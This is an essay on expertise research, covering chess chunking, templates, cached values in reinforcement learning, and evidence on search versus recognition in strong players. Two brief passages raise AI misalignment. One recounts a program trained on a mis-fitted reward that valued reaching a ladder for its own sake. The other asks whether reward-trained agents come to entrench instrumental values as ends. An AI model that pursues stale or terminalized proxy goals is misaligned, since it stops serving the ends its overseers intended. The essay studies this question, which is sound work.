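# Chunking, intuition and automatic skill in human experts, and what they suggest about cached values in AI agents

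## What does it mean to store a skill or a value instead of working it out?

Expertise research, a branch of psychology, compares people who are very good at something, such as chess, physics or firefighting, with people who are less good at it, and much of it is about memory. Strong chess players store many familiar groups of pieces in long-term memory and recognise each group as a single unit, which psychologists call a chunk. Adriaan de Groot, who asked players to think aloud while they chose a move, concluded that with experience "abstraction is replaced by perception", meaning that the strong player sees at once what the beginner has to infer. People often generalise from such findings that the more competent a person becomes, the more they rely on stored patterns and the less on explicit reasoning.

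The rule is plausible but vague. The textbook chapter *How Experts Differ from Novices* reports that the masters and the weaker players in de Groot's study both searched broadly and deeply through the possible moves, but the masters considered better moves. Whether the masters "relied more on stored patterns" depends on what we mean by that phrase, including what a person can store and what the alternative to storing is.

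### Execution, selection and value

A person can store how to carry out an action. Du, Krakauer and Haith (2022), in *The relationship between habits and motor skills in humans*, describe this side of skill as the ability to repeat a movement accurately and consistently, as when a darts player's throws all land near the bullseye. A person can also store which action suits a situation. For example, an elite footballer picks the right pass from many before a defender can close in. And a person can store how good something is, for instance that an extra rook is a large advantage or that a certain supplier is worth the trouble.

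Errors show most clearly that skill at an action, the value placed on its goal, and the link from situation to action are separate. In an example from Du and colleagues, someone whose phone icons have just moved may go on tapping the old spot. The tap is precise, and the person is right to want the app. Only the link from situation to action is out of date. *Associations do not energize behavior* recounts a related distinction that the psychologist Kurt Lewin drew between "habits of execution" and habits directed at satisfying a need. The two often occur together, as when a cocaine addict with no cocaine sniffs a substitute powder, but on Lewin's account only the habit of execution becomes faster or readier with repetition. A well-practised movement is therefore poor evidence that a person's values have changed.

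Storing a result saves the work of computing it again. For example, *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* notes that children add two and two on their fingers, while adults simply recall the answer. In *The multiple effects of practice*, Haith and Krakauer (2018) argue that people cache (store for reuse) the results of computations they need often, and that this one principle explains why practice makes people faster, makes their behaviour more habitual and reduces their mental load. In *The intelligent reflex*, Krakauer writes that motor skills consist in part of "cached policies". A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in each situation, so the performer looks up the action instead of deriving it.

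Amortization means doing computation in advance so that later decisions need little of it. Suppose a clerk needs three minutes with a rulebook to find out whether a form needs a stamp. Memorising the rules takes two hours, as long as forty lookups. If recall then takes almost no time, the clerk saves time overall from the forty-first form onward, at least while the rules stay the same.

### Means, ends and cached values

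Something has terminal value for a person if they want it for itself, and instrumental value if it is good only because it leads to something else. In chess, for example, Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that a player cares about protecting the queen only insofar as it helps to win. One could therefore describe everything the player ultimately wants by giving a won position 1, a lost position −1 and every other position 0, without assigning any value to the queen.

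Outside games, it is harder to tell what someone values for its own sake from what they value as a means to something else, because their choices alone do not show it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case a healthier ice cream would suit her much better.

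Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take, distinguishes precisely between reward and value. Reward is what the agent receives now, while value is a forecast of the total reward it will receive from the current situation onward. For example, a chess position with a queen safely placed in a winning attack has a high value even if it gives no immediate reward.

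An agent can get such a forecast in two ways. One is deliberation, which means choosing by working out consequences at the time of the decision. This requires knowing what each action leads to and how valuable the results are. Their value can change with the agent's condition. In an example from the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, water is more valuable to someone who is thirsty. Deliberation that runs several steps ahead is called look-ahead search. The other way is to remember how things turned out before. The neuroscientists Daw, Niv and Dayan named this caching in their 2005 paper *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. In caching, the agent attaches to an action or situation a single number that sums up how much reward it should bring in the long run.

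A cached value is a stored estimate of how good a situation or action is, which the agent uses without working out the consequences again. If the situation or action was good only because it led to something else, the estimate is a cached instrumental value. Daw and colleagues stress that searching through a branching set of futures takes memory and time and invites mistakes. Recalling a single number takes almost no memory or time, but the number doesn't show how it was derived. *Putting desire on a budget*, a paper on dopamine, calls cached values "inscrutable": the agent cannot check them against what it wants today.

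A cached instrumental value is still a forecast, and bad results can correct it. Terminalization is the further step in which an agent comes to value a means for itself, so that no disappointing result would count against it. Van Roy describes a mistake of this kind that came from outside the agent, in the reward it was trained on. Researchers fitted a reward function to people's choices between clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People had preferred clips that brought the key closer, and the fitted function counted that progress as a reward in its own right. The program trained on this reward climbed the ladder and stalled at the top.

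### A clerk, a stamp and a change of rules

A small example shows how a cached value forms and how it goes stale. A clerk finds that stamping a certain form leads to a payment worth 10. The clerk keeps one number for the stamp, which starts at 0, and after each occasion revises it halfway towards what just happened:

new value = old value + 0.5 × (result − old value)

After the first payment, the stored value is 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. After the second it is 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5, and after the third it is 8.75. Then a new rule makes the stamp useless. A clerk who reads the rule and works out its consequences immediately values the stamp at 0, without having to try it. If the clerk relies on the stored value instead, it stays at 8.75 until the clerk tries the stamp and gets nothing. It then falls to about 4.4, and to about 2.2 after a second failed try.

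In the last column of the table, the clerk must first fetch the form from another floor. Payment never directly follows the trip, so on reaching the desk, the clerk revises the trip's value towards the value stored for the stamp at that moment. Daw and colleagues use the term "bootstrapping" for this use of one estimate to train another.

| Occasion | Payment | Stamp, by working out consequences | Stamp, stored value afterwards | Fetching the form, stored value afterwards |
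|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 8.75 | 5 |
| *New rule* | – | 0 | 8.75 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

The first time after the new rule, the stored value of fetching rises from 5 to 6.9, because the clerk updates it using the stamp's stored value, which has not yet been corrected. The further a means is from the end it serves, the later its stored value reflects the change.

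What the clerk does depends on the alternatives. If another task reliably yields 3, and the forms are already on the desk, the clerk wastes two stamps before the stored value drops below 3 and the clerk switches tasks. If the clerk goes on leave the day the rule changes, the stored value will still be 8.75 a year later, because this formula lowers it only when the clerk tries stamping again.

Under this formula, long practice makes a stored value only slightly harder to change. The value is 8.75 after three payments and practically 10 after a hundred, but four failures bring it below 1 in either case. If the clerk instead stores the plain average of all past payments, halving the value takes three failures after three payments and a hundred failures after a hundred payments. So we can't tell whether experience entrenches people's values just from knowing that they cache them. It depends on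 how people revise what they have stored, and we need experiments to find that out.

The two clerks are also extremes. In *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) describe a "plan-until-habit" scheme, in which people and machines simulate the future to a limited depth and use stored values for whatever lies beyond it. A clerk who plans this way thinks one step ahead, sees that fetching the form makes it possible to stamp it, and uses the stored 8.75 for everything after that. Because the 8.75 is outdated, the clerk is still wrong despite having deliberated. Deliberation corrects an outdated value only if it reaches far enough ahead to replace it.

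Finally, some behaviour may persist with no stored value behind it. A clerk might stamp a form just because it is there. The clerk isn't predicting payment, so going unpaid can't prove a prediction wrong. Psychologists disagree about how much of habit is like this. Model-free learning stores the values of actions but no picture of how they bring about results. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* notes that in both this kind of learning and classic habit theory, people respond to past rewards and not to current goals. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that model-free learning depends entirely on the worth of outcomes, and so fails to capture the independence from outcomes that distinguishes habits. The objection seems right as a matter of definition, but in practice an experimenter who watches someone keep stamping for a short while will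 often be unable to tell whether a stored value is involved.

### Four ways to rely on what is stored

The claim that experts rely more on stored patterns can now mean at least four things:

- (a) Experts make more of their decisions without deliberation.
- (b) Experts put less thinking into each decision.
- (c) Experts' performance falls less when someone takes away their thinking time.
- (d) Experts' behaviour persists longer after a means has stopped paying.

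For the clerk, (a) is the share of forms stamped without opening the rulebook, and (b) is how few minutes the clerk spends on each form. The two measures can differ, because a clerk who always opens the rulebook but knows exactly which page to turn to scores low on (a) and high on (b). Neither measure fits De Groot's masters well, because they deliberated and do not seem to have searched less than weaker players did.

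Measure (c) concerns what a person can do under time pressure. Du and colleagues express it as a trade-off between speed and accuracy, in which skilled people need less time to select a suitable action, or select better ones when time is short. This is good evidence that a person has stored something useful. It is weaker evidence about how experts decide when they have time, because someone with excellent first impressions may still gain a lot from thinking for another ten minutes, and may choose to do so. Good results at speed could also come from faster search, with no change in the role of memory.

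Only (d) directly concerns whether people keep using means that no longer serve their ends. Devaluation experiments try to measure it by making an outcome worthless and seeing whether the behaviour that produced it continues. There is some reason to expect (d) to rise with the others, because if Haith and Krakauer are right that speed, habit and reduced mental effort all come from caching, a person who gains speed should also lose some flexibility. But how much they lose depends on what they do when circumstances change. For example, a clerk who stamps from memory all year but opens the rulebook whenever a notice comes round relies heavily on stored patterns by (a), (b) and (c), but hardly at all by (d). The common rule about experts makes it easy to infer persistence from the other three measures, which would be a mistake.

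An AI agent that learns from reward may also come to store values for things that were at first only means to what it was trained to achieve. Would a more capable agent drop those values because it can work out when they no longer serve their purpose, or would further training entrench them further?

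## What do chess masters store?

De Groot's masters searched much as weaker players did, but they remembered positions far better. De Groot showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game, took it away after 2 to 15 seconds, and asked them to rebuild it on another board. Researchers now usually show the position for five seconds. Gobet (1998) reports in *Expert Memory* that after 2 to 5 seconds the grandmaster put 93% of the pieces on the right squares, while the weakest participant, a good club player, placed barely half correctly.

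De Groot tested few people, and *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* notes that critics have also faulted his statistics and his choice of participants. But other researchers have since repeated the memory result with other players. The result is puzzling because a middle-game position has about 25 pieces, and people can hold and manipulate only a handful of items at once in working memory. Masters don't simply have better memories, because they lose nearly all of their advantage when experimenters scatter the same pieces over the board at random.

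### Two tasks and a two-second pause

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists Chase and Simon proposed that masters have the same working memory as everyone else but fill it with chunks. If a master has room for five items and remembers more than 20 pieces, each item must be a chunk of four or five pieces. To test this, Chase and Simon needed a way to tell where one chunk ends and the next begins.

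Chase and Simon studied three people: a master, a beginner and a Class A player, a strong amateur with an Elo rating of roughly 1800 to 2000. (Elo ratings measure playing strength and can be used to calculate the expected score between two players.) In the copying task, the player rebuilt a position that stayed in view on a second board, glancing at it as often as they liked. Chase and Simon assumed that a player picks up one chunk per glance. On videotape, pieces placed after a single glance usually followed each other within two seconds. When the player looked back at the original between two pieces, the gap averaged 2.8 seconds for the master and 3.5 for the beginner.

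In the recall task, the player saw the position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory, so Chase and Simon had to use pauses instead of glances. They guessed that a pause of more than two seconds marks the same kind of border as a new glance. To check this, they recorded how each piece related to the one placed just before it: whether one attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or type. In the copying task, pieces from a single glance had many such relations, while pieces on either side of a new glance had about as many as two pieces picked by chance. In the recall task, pieces placed before and after a pause differed in the same way depending on whether the pause was shorter or longer than two seconds. The pattern of relations across short pauses correlated at 0.89 with the pattern within glances, and the pattern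 across long pauses correlated at 0.91 with the pattern between glances. The two tasks locate the borders by different means, so their agreement is good evidence that the borders are real.

A castled king is a typical chunk. Castling moves the king towards the corner, behind a row of pawns. White's king then often stands on the square g1, with pawns on f2, g2 and h2 and a knight on f3. A master can remember this as one familiar arrangement, while a beginner has to remember where each of the five pieces stands. Of the 77 chunks that Chase and Simon identified in the master's recall, 60 were castled kings, chains of pawns or clusters of pieces of one colour.

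After a first look at middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. On random positions, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real ones, and playing strength made no difference. In another test, with nine positions from published games, the master recognised four of the games within a second but recalled those positions only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79%). He seems to have relied on familiar parts of the positions and gained little from recognising the whole game.

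The master's chunks were larger than the other players', but he also recalled more of them, 7.7 per middle-game position against 5.7 for the Class A player and 5.3 for the beginner. If players differed only in the size of their chunks, they should all have recalled about the same number. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures, or that he might be working out where the remaining pieces would normally stand.

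### Where the figure of 50,000 comes from

The often-cited figure of 50,000 chunks for a chess master was extrapolated from a computer program's results, not counted. Simon and Gilmartin wrote the program, which stored patterns of pieces and then attempted the recall task. It did better than a Class A player and worse than a master. From its results, they estimated that a program would need 10,000 to 100,000 patterns to recall as much as a master does. Later writers shortened this range to 50,000.

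The method cannot give a precise figure. In a later simulation, Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, found that the percentage of pieces recalled grew with the logarithm of the number of stored patterns:

percentage recalled = a + b × log(number of patterns)

On such a curve, every doubling of the store adds the same number of percentage points. If a program uses its patterns slightly less well than a person does, and so scores a few points lower with the same number of patterns, the estimate of how many patterns the person has may be off by a factor of two or more.

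Dennis Holding, a psychologist who became the theory's chief critic, thought that 2,500 chunks might be enough. He argued that a chunk records how pieces relate to each other but not where they stand on the board, so one chunk could serve for a castled king on either wing and of either colour. Gobet and Simon tested this by showing 25 players mirror images of chess positions. Swapping left and right preserves every attack and defence but moves the castled king from g1 to b1, where players see it less often. Masters recalled 77% of the pieces in normal positions and 63% in reversed ones. Class A players recalled 35% and 28%. In the simulation, which stored every pattern with its location, recall fell by an average of 11 percentage points, close to the players' 10.

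This is strong evidence against chunks that ignore location altogether, but it does not confirm the figure of 50,000. Holding had also made the more modest suggestion that one chunk serves for both colours, which would halve the estimate. Gobet and Simon also flipped positions from top to bottom, which swaps White's and Black's arrangements, and found no reliable difference in recall. That result fits Holding's suggestion, but it also fits the view that masters store the colours separately, because the simulation did so and its recall fell by only two points after the flip. The safest estimate is that masters know tens of thousands of patterns, though this could be wrong by a large factor.

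### Random boards, computer screens and templates

The 1973 experiment had only one master, who was out of practice. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) repeated it with 26 players on a computer. *Chunks in expert memory* (Gobet and Clarkson) then gave 12 players the tasks both on a computer and with real boards and pieces. The table shows how much players recalled after five seconds.

| Study | Players | Game positions | Random positions |
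|---|---|---|---|
| Gobet and Simon | Masters | 92% | 19% |
| | Experts (the class below master) | 57% | 14% |
| | Class A | 32% | 12% |
| Gobet and Clarkson | Masters | 70% | 22% |
| | Class B | 45% | 17% |
| | Novices | 17% | 14% |

The last column suggests that experts also have a small advantage on random positions. It was not statistically significant in either study, but Gobet and Simon report that it appears consistently across experiments. Summaries of this research, such as Reingold and Sheridan (2023), usually report no advantage on random positions. A small advantage is consistent with the theory, because even a random arrangement will contain a few familiar groups by accident, and someone who knows more groups will find more of them. In the 1996 simulation, recall of random positions also rose as the program learned more patterns, reaching 23%.

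Estimates of chunk size needed a larger correction. Gobet and Clarkson's masters recalled about equally well with a real chess set and on a computer, but their largest chunk averaged 7.5 pieces with the real set and 14.8 on the computer. Players also recalled fewer chunks on the computer, always under three on average, compared with up to 4.8 with the real set. This is probably because a hand holds only four or five chess pieces, so a player using a real set has to stop in the middle of a chunk to pick up more, and the pause looks like the end of the chunk. The computer figures have a different weakness. Experimenters must subtract the time spent moving the mouse before they can apply the two-second rule, and subtracting too much would merge separate chunks. In their 1998 study, Gobet and Simon calculated the mouse time in two ways and reached the same conclusions with both.

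In several experiments, a distracting task between seeing a position and rebuilding it did little damage to players' recall. This finding was harder for the original theory to explain, because if players hold chunks only in working memory, the distraction should wipe out most of what they saw. Some of the information must therefore reach long-term memory within seconds, although the theory held that learning a single new chunk takes about eight seconds.

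Gobet and Simon's answer was the template, a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots that a player can quickly fill with details of the present case. The core might be a dozen pieces that usually stand in the same places after a particular opening. The slots hold what varies, such as the square of one bishop or a smaller chunk on the far wing. A master who recognises the opening knows at once where most of the pieces stand and needs only to fill in the rest. Gobet and Simon suggest that learning a template may take hours, but that filling a slot takes a fraction of a second. Templates explain why the chunks are very large, why there are few of them and why distraction has only a weak effect. A rival account, long-term working memory theory, also explains the weak effect of distraction, by rapid storage in long-term memory, but it makes no definite prediction about the size of chunks.

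### From patterns to moves

Chase and Simon proposed that memory for positions helps masters play well because a recognised pattern brings possible moves to mind. The pattern works as the "if" part of a rule, such as "if there is an isolated enemy pawn, consider putting a knight in front of it." This would let masters find good moves quickly with only moderate search.

Holding objected that this gives memory too much credit. Most of the chunks in the 1973 study were too small to be informative, and most consisted of pawns, which he thought suggest few moves. He mainly argued that recognising patterns on the board can only help with the first move, while strong play depends on looking ahead. He and Reynolds asked players rated from 1000 to 2200 to memorise random positions and then find the best move. The stronger players remembered no more than the weaker ones, but they found better moves.

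In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon answer each point. Chess players have written whole books on which plans suit which pawn structures. Holding may have been partly right that the chunks described in 1973 were too small, but later work found larger ones. Chase and Simon had said from the start that recognition continues while a player looks ahead. The player imagines a move, pictures the resulting position, recognises patterns in it, and gets ideas for the next move. A random position may therefore contain nothing familiar at first but become more familiar three moves later, which a memory test on the original position would miss.

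The reply shows that Holding's experiment does not refute the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since familiar patterns could always appear some moves later. The recall experiments do not settle the matter either, because they show that masters have stored patterns but not that those patterns produce the moves. How much masters search, and how much they gain from it, is a separate dispute.

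### Does a pattern also carry a verdict?

A pattern that suggests a move is a stored link from a situation to an action, whereas a cached value would link the situation to an evaluation, such as "White is better here." Gobet and Simon say that templates can include a partial evaluation of the position, but the recall task cannot test this because players only have to recall where the pieces were.

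In *Intuition in chess* (2023), Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues asked 63 players to evaluate positions directly. The players ranged from candidate masters rated just above 2000 to members of the world elite, one of them rated above 2800. Each player saw 56 positions from recent professional games for five seconds each, and after each one rated it on a seven-point scale from a decisive advantage for Black (−3) through equality (0) to a decisive advantage for White (+3). The error was the distance between the player's rating and that of a strong chess program.

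The average error fell with skill, from 1.58 for candidate masters to 1.52 for masters, 1.39 for international players and 1.17 for the world-class group. Elo rating accounted for 44% of the differences in error between players. The better players did not take longer to answer, and error was still linked to skill in answers given within a second of the board disappearing.

These judgements were still rough. The researchers chose eight positions for each of the seven ratings, so answering "equal" every time would have given an average error of (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 7, or about 1.71. Candidate masters, who would beat nearly any casual player, did only 8% better than this, and world-class players did 32% better. All groups did worst on positions where one side was far ahead. Chassy and colleagues suggest that players learn less about such positions because they are rare in practice.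 But the same errors would appear if unsure players chose ratings near the middle of the scale.

The study shows that strong players can judge a position better at a glance, but not how they do it. Chassy and colleagues consider whether players could go through a checklist of material, king safety and so on in five seconds. They reply that just counting two dozen pieces at the speed of ordinary speech would take longer. This is not very convincing, since a strong player can probably see that one side is a rook ahead without counting aloud. A more serious alternative is that players quickly search through possible moves. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* found that elite players deliberate even with less than a minute to move. Some of them may be able to work through a short line of moves in five seconds.

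Chassy and colleagues also found larger errors on crowded boards (1.50) than on sparse ones (1.31). This fits the idea that players build up their judgement chunk by chunk, and counts against the view of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart that experts immediately grasp a situation as a whole, without assembling it from parts. However, a player who was quickly calculating moves would also find crowded boards harder, because there are more moves to consider. The researchers did not measure anyone's chunks, so the step from stored patterns to stored evaluations remains an inference.

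Mirror images would make a better test. Swapping left and right makes the patterns less familiar but doesn't change the correct evaluation, unless a player still has the right to castle. If strong players judged mirrored positions less accurately after five seconds, their judgement would have to depend partly on stored patterns. Even then, the patterns might only help them search faster, with no evaluations stored alongside them.

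## Do stronger chess players think less, or only more selectively?

Both sides in this dispute accept that masters search ahead. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, write that recognition gives a master a "first approximation" that is good enough for speed chess, but that professional play also takes search. Holding thought that general knowledge guides the search. The two sides disagree about what a player gains between club level and mastery. If the gain is mostly patterns, a shortage of time should harm a master's play less than a club player's, and the master should have little need to look further ahead than the club player. If it is mostly better search, a shortage of time should harm the master's play at least as much, and the master should look further ahead whenever there is time.

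### Kasparov on several boards at once

Garry Kasparov, for years the world's strongest player, sometimes played a whole national team at once, on four to eight boards. He had to divide his attention among the boards, while each opponent had only one game. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of recognition processes and look-ahead search*, found that he played only slightly below his tournament rating in these matches, and concluded that recognition contributes much more to skill at this level than looking ahead does.

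Whether the drop was slight is open to dispute. The gap between two Elo ratings translates into an expected score per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts a half:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, put Kasparov's rating drop in simultaneous matches at 100 points, which would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth. By the Elo formula, Kasparov at full strength would score an average of 0.64 points per game against himself at the lower rating.

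The figure is also imprecise. The psychologists Chabris and Hearst criticized the 1996 paper for not reporting how much Kasparov's results varied. Gobet then reported the variation for a larger set of matches in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. Kasparov's median performance was 2682, and the middle half of his results covered a range of about 200 points, twice the drop.

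Even an exact figure for Kasparov would not settle the main question, because we also need to know how much weaker players lose under the same conditions. If a club player's performance dropped by only 50 rating points against six equally strong opponents at once, Kasparov would depend on thinking time more than the club player does.

### What blitz results can show

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) analysed three samples of blitz tournaments, in which a player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9). Other researchers often cite this result as evidence that chess skill is mainly recognition, although Burns called search "undoubtedly important".

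That reading assumes that blitz leaves no time to calculate, which *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (Chang and Lane, 2016) disputed. The study found that blitz players make most moves very quickly and spend much longer on a few important ones, as recounted in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (Chang and Lane, 2018). For example, a player who makes thirty moves at two seconds each in a five-minute game has four minutes left, enough for 24 seconds on each of the next ten. Chang and Lane also found that stronger players calculated more, and more accurately. So the same people may win at blitz and at slow chess partly because they search better in both.

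A correlation is also unaffected by how large the gaps between players are. Suppose that one player is rated 200 points above another. The Elo formula predicts that the stronger player will score 0.76 per game in slow chess. Suppose also that in fast games this player scores only 0.70 (an invented figure). Running the formula backwards gives the effective gap:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(0.70 ÷ 0.30) ≈ 147

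Suppose players rated 1800, 2000, 2200 and 2400 in slow chess perform at 1800, 1947, 2094 and 2242 in fast chess. The two sets of ratings correlate perfectly, so fast results account for 100% of the variance in slow ratings, even though the shortage of time has cut every lead between the players by more than a quarter. Elo ratings also compare players only with each other, so all four could be making much worse moves in fast chess without any effect on these numbers.

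Differences in skill predict results less well when players have less time. Van Harreveld and his colleagues found this both in games on an online chess server and in world championship matches. They conclude that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. Burns also found that blitz narrows the gaps between players, but in the tournaments he studied it narrowed them less among stronger players, as one would expect if those players relied more on recognition.

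I would not put much weight on either result as a measure of search, because time pressure also makes games more random. Suppose our two players choose moves exactly as well as before, but a slip of the hand or an expired clock decides 23% of their fast games, with each player equally likely to benefit. The stronger player then scores 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.5 = 0.70, and the gap again shrinks to 147 points, this time for reasons unrelated to search.

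### Grandmasters' blunders

Chabris and Hearst tried to avoid these problems by judging the quality of the moves. They used six editions of a Monaco tournament where top grandmasters played rapid games, at less than 30 seconds per move, and blindfold games, at about the same speed but without seeing the position. They compared these with slow games between the same players, at about three minutes per move. A chess program counted blunders, which in most of the analysis were moves it rated at least one and a half pawns worse than the best move.

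Gobet reports that Chabris and Hearst found grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. The difference between the two fast conditions, rapid and blindfold, was not statistically reliable. Chabris and Hearst called the decline in quality from slow to rapid play substantial and took it as evidence that search is more important than Chase and Simon had allowed.

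Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Thinking time fell more than sixfold, but blunders rose by only 36.5%. He would have expected a bigger increase if grandmasters depended mainly on search, assuming the number of positions they examine is proportional to the time they have.

This argument leaves out how fast a tree of possible moves grows. If a player considers three moves at every turn, each extra turn of look-ahead triples the number of positions. Examining only a sixth as many positions shortens the look-ahead by about 1.6 turns, since 3 to the power of 1.6 is roughly 6. A player who relied entirely on search could lose that much depth and still foresee most blunders.

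Gobet makes a stronger argument when he says that no one can tell whether 36.5% is a lot without knowing how many more blunders weaker players make at the same speeds. He also points out that the program detected only gross mistakes, while grandmasters may lose more games through an accumulation of small ones. The Monaco games show that grandmasters play better with more time, but they can't show whether grandmasters need that time more or less than other people do.

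### How far ahead players look

The second kind of evidence is how much players think when they are free to do so. In de Groot's study, Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, and the best players did not consider many more moves than the others. Later studies found somewhat larger differences in search. According to Gobet and Simon, Charness's 1981 work and later studies by others support the view that stronger players search slightly deeper on average, though not more widely. In the title of a 2004 paper, Campitelli and Gobet made the stronger claim that skilled players "search more and deeper".

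Gobet is a leading defender of the pattern theory, and his claim is consistent with it. His 1997 paper, *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, lists several ways in which templates (large chunks with open slots) make it easier to look ahead. For example, a player who recognises an imagined position can store it quickly, and can think about types of position as well as single moves. Templates also reduce search, because a player who knows at once that a position is bad has no reason to examine it further. In Gobet's computer simulations, the net effect was that average depth of search rose with skill.

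One of these simulations had 150,000 chunks, which Gobet takes to be about grandmaster level. Of the moves the program considered while looking ahead, 62% came from templates, 23% from smaller chunks, and 15% from general rules of thumb. These figures describe a program and may not hold for people, but they show that a player can search more while also relying more on stored patterns, because memory can supply the moves to search.

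Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, tested how much deliberation improves chess players' moves. They gave experts and less skilled players problems with a clear best move, and used a chess program to compare the move each player first preferred with the one they finally chose. Both groups chose significantly better moves after deliberating, on easy problems as well as hard ones. This counts against the idea that experts no longer benefit from deliberation. However, calculation probably helps more in problems with one clear solution than in ordinary positions, where several moves may be almost equally good.

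### Learning a new game

Chess is too complicated for researchers to infer from a player's moves exactly how far that player looked ahead. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion possible positions, so players have plenty of room to plan.

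They modelled each player as a search program that first makes a quick estimate of how good a position is. It counts certain features, such as particular arrangements of pieces, and multiplies each count by a weight. This estimate works like a cached value, and the program then looks ahead to improve on it. Suppose it is choosing between two moves, estimated at 2.3 and 1.8. It examines the first one further and finds three replies for the opponent, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. The opponent will choose the reply that leaves 0.3, so the program lowers its estimate of the first move to 0.3 and turns to the second. It ignores moves with poor initial estimates. To make human-like mistakes, it also adds random errors to its estimates and sometimes overlooks a feature.

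Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the program to each person's moves. Among 40 people who played each other, it predicted about 41% of the moves it had not been fitted to, far more than chance. It also predicted, less accurately, how long people took and where they looked. Thirty observers who knew the game could hardly tell its play from people's and were right 55% of the time.

In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points between the first and the last. For each session, van Opheusden and colleagues used the fitted models to estimate planning depth (the length of the best line of play the program had found), how often the player overlooked a feature, and heuristic quality (how closely the player's quick estimates matched the true values of positions). They then repeated the analysis on 1,000 users of a mobile app who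 had each played at least 100 games, roughly as many as the laboratory participants.

| | 30 learners in the laboratory | 1,000 app users |
|---|---|---|
| Planning depth | Rose (worth about 36 Elo points) | Rose |
| Overlooked features | Fell (worth about 46 points) | Fell |
| Heuristic quality | Fell slightly (cost about 7 points) | Rose |

The three laboratory figures add up to about 75 points, which leaves some of the gain unexplained. The estimates for planning and attention are too uncertain to show which contributed more. But the learners looked about one move further ahead in the last session than in the first and missed less, and their improvement clearly did not come from better stored evaluations.

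They also played faster, spending fewer seconds on each move while looking more steps ahead. Whether skilled people put less thinking into each decision therefore depends on how we measure thinking. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest a possible explanation. In a memory test, better players were better at reconstructing exactly those features that the model uses to evaluate positions. If a player takes in these features more readily, they can evaluate more positions per second and so search deeper in the same time.

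The app users' quick estimates improved while the laboratory learners' did not, because the app users started with worse estimates and had more to learn. Their heuristic quality was 0.48 in the first 20 games, compared with 0.53 in the first laboratory session. The laboratory learners may have started close to the ceiling.

Planning depth is inferred from people's moves, so the estimates should be read with caution. The model estimates that people plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than players report. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that only the first few of these moves form a definite plan, and that the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When they made it stop sooner, the estimated depth fell but still increased with expertise. They also ran an experiment that gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth rose with the time limit, as it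 should if it measures how much people compute, but people did not play better with more time. According to the model, they overlooked more features when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper search.

A larger limitation is that these people were learners. They had played about 100 games of a new game, whereas chess masters put in thousands of hours. Gobet and Waters's response, *Searching for answers* (2023), says that the study contributes to an important debate and shows that players search deeper as they improve. It also describes the game as "relatively simple". This matters because people can't improve much by memorising when there is little to memorise. Anyone can see that three in a row is nearly four in a row, but a chess player may need years to learn which pawn structures are weak. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect that experts in chess or Go would also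 gain from knowing features that are not obvious to a beginner. So their experiment is good evidence that search improves early in learning, but weak evidence about what separates a master from a strong amateur.

### Where stronger players spend their time

Records from online chess show how long millions of people take over real moves. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, picked two middle-game positions that had each occurred in more than 12,000 games. In one, the move that looks best at first is the best, so thinking brings no benefit. In the other, looking deeper reveals a move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

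In the first position, stronger players took less time than weaker ones and made better moves. In the second, players of all levels took longer when the game allowed it, but the weaker players added the most time and improved the most. The stronger players already made good moves in the fastest games, though they too improved with more time. This supports the pattern theory, because the stronger players were hurt less by having little time. But the evidence comes from only two positions, and a player who already makes a nearly perfect move has little to gain by thinking longer. Players also chose whether to play fast or slow games, so those in the slow games may have differed in other ways.

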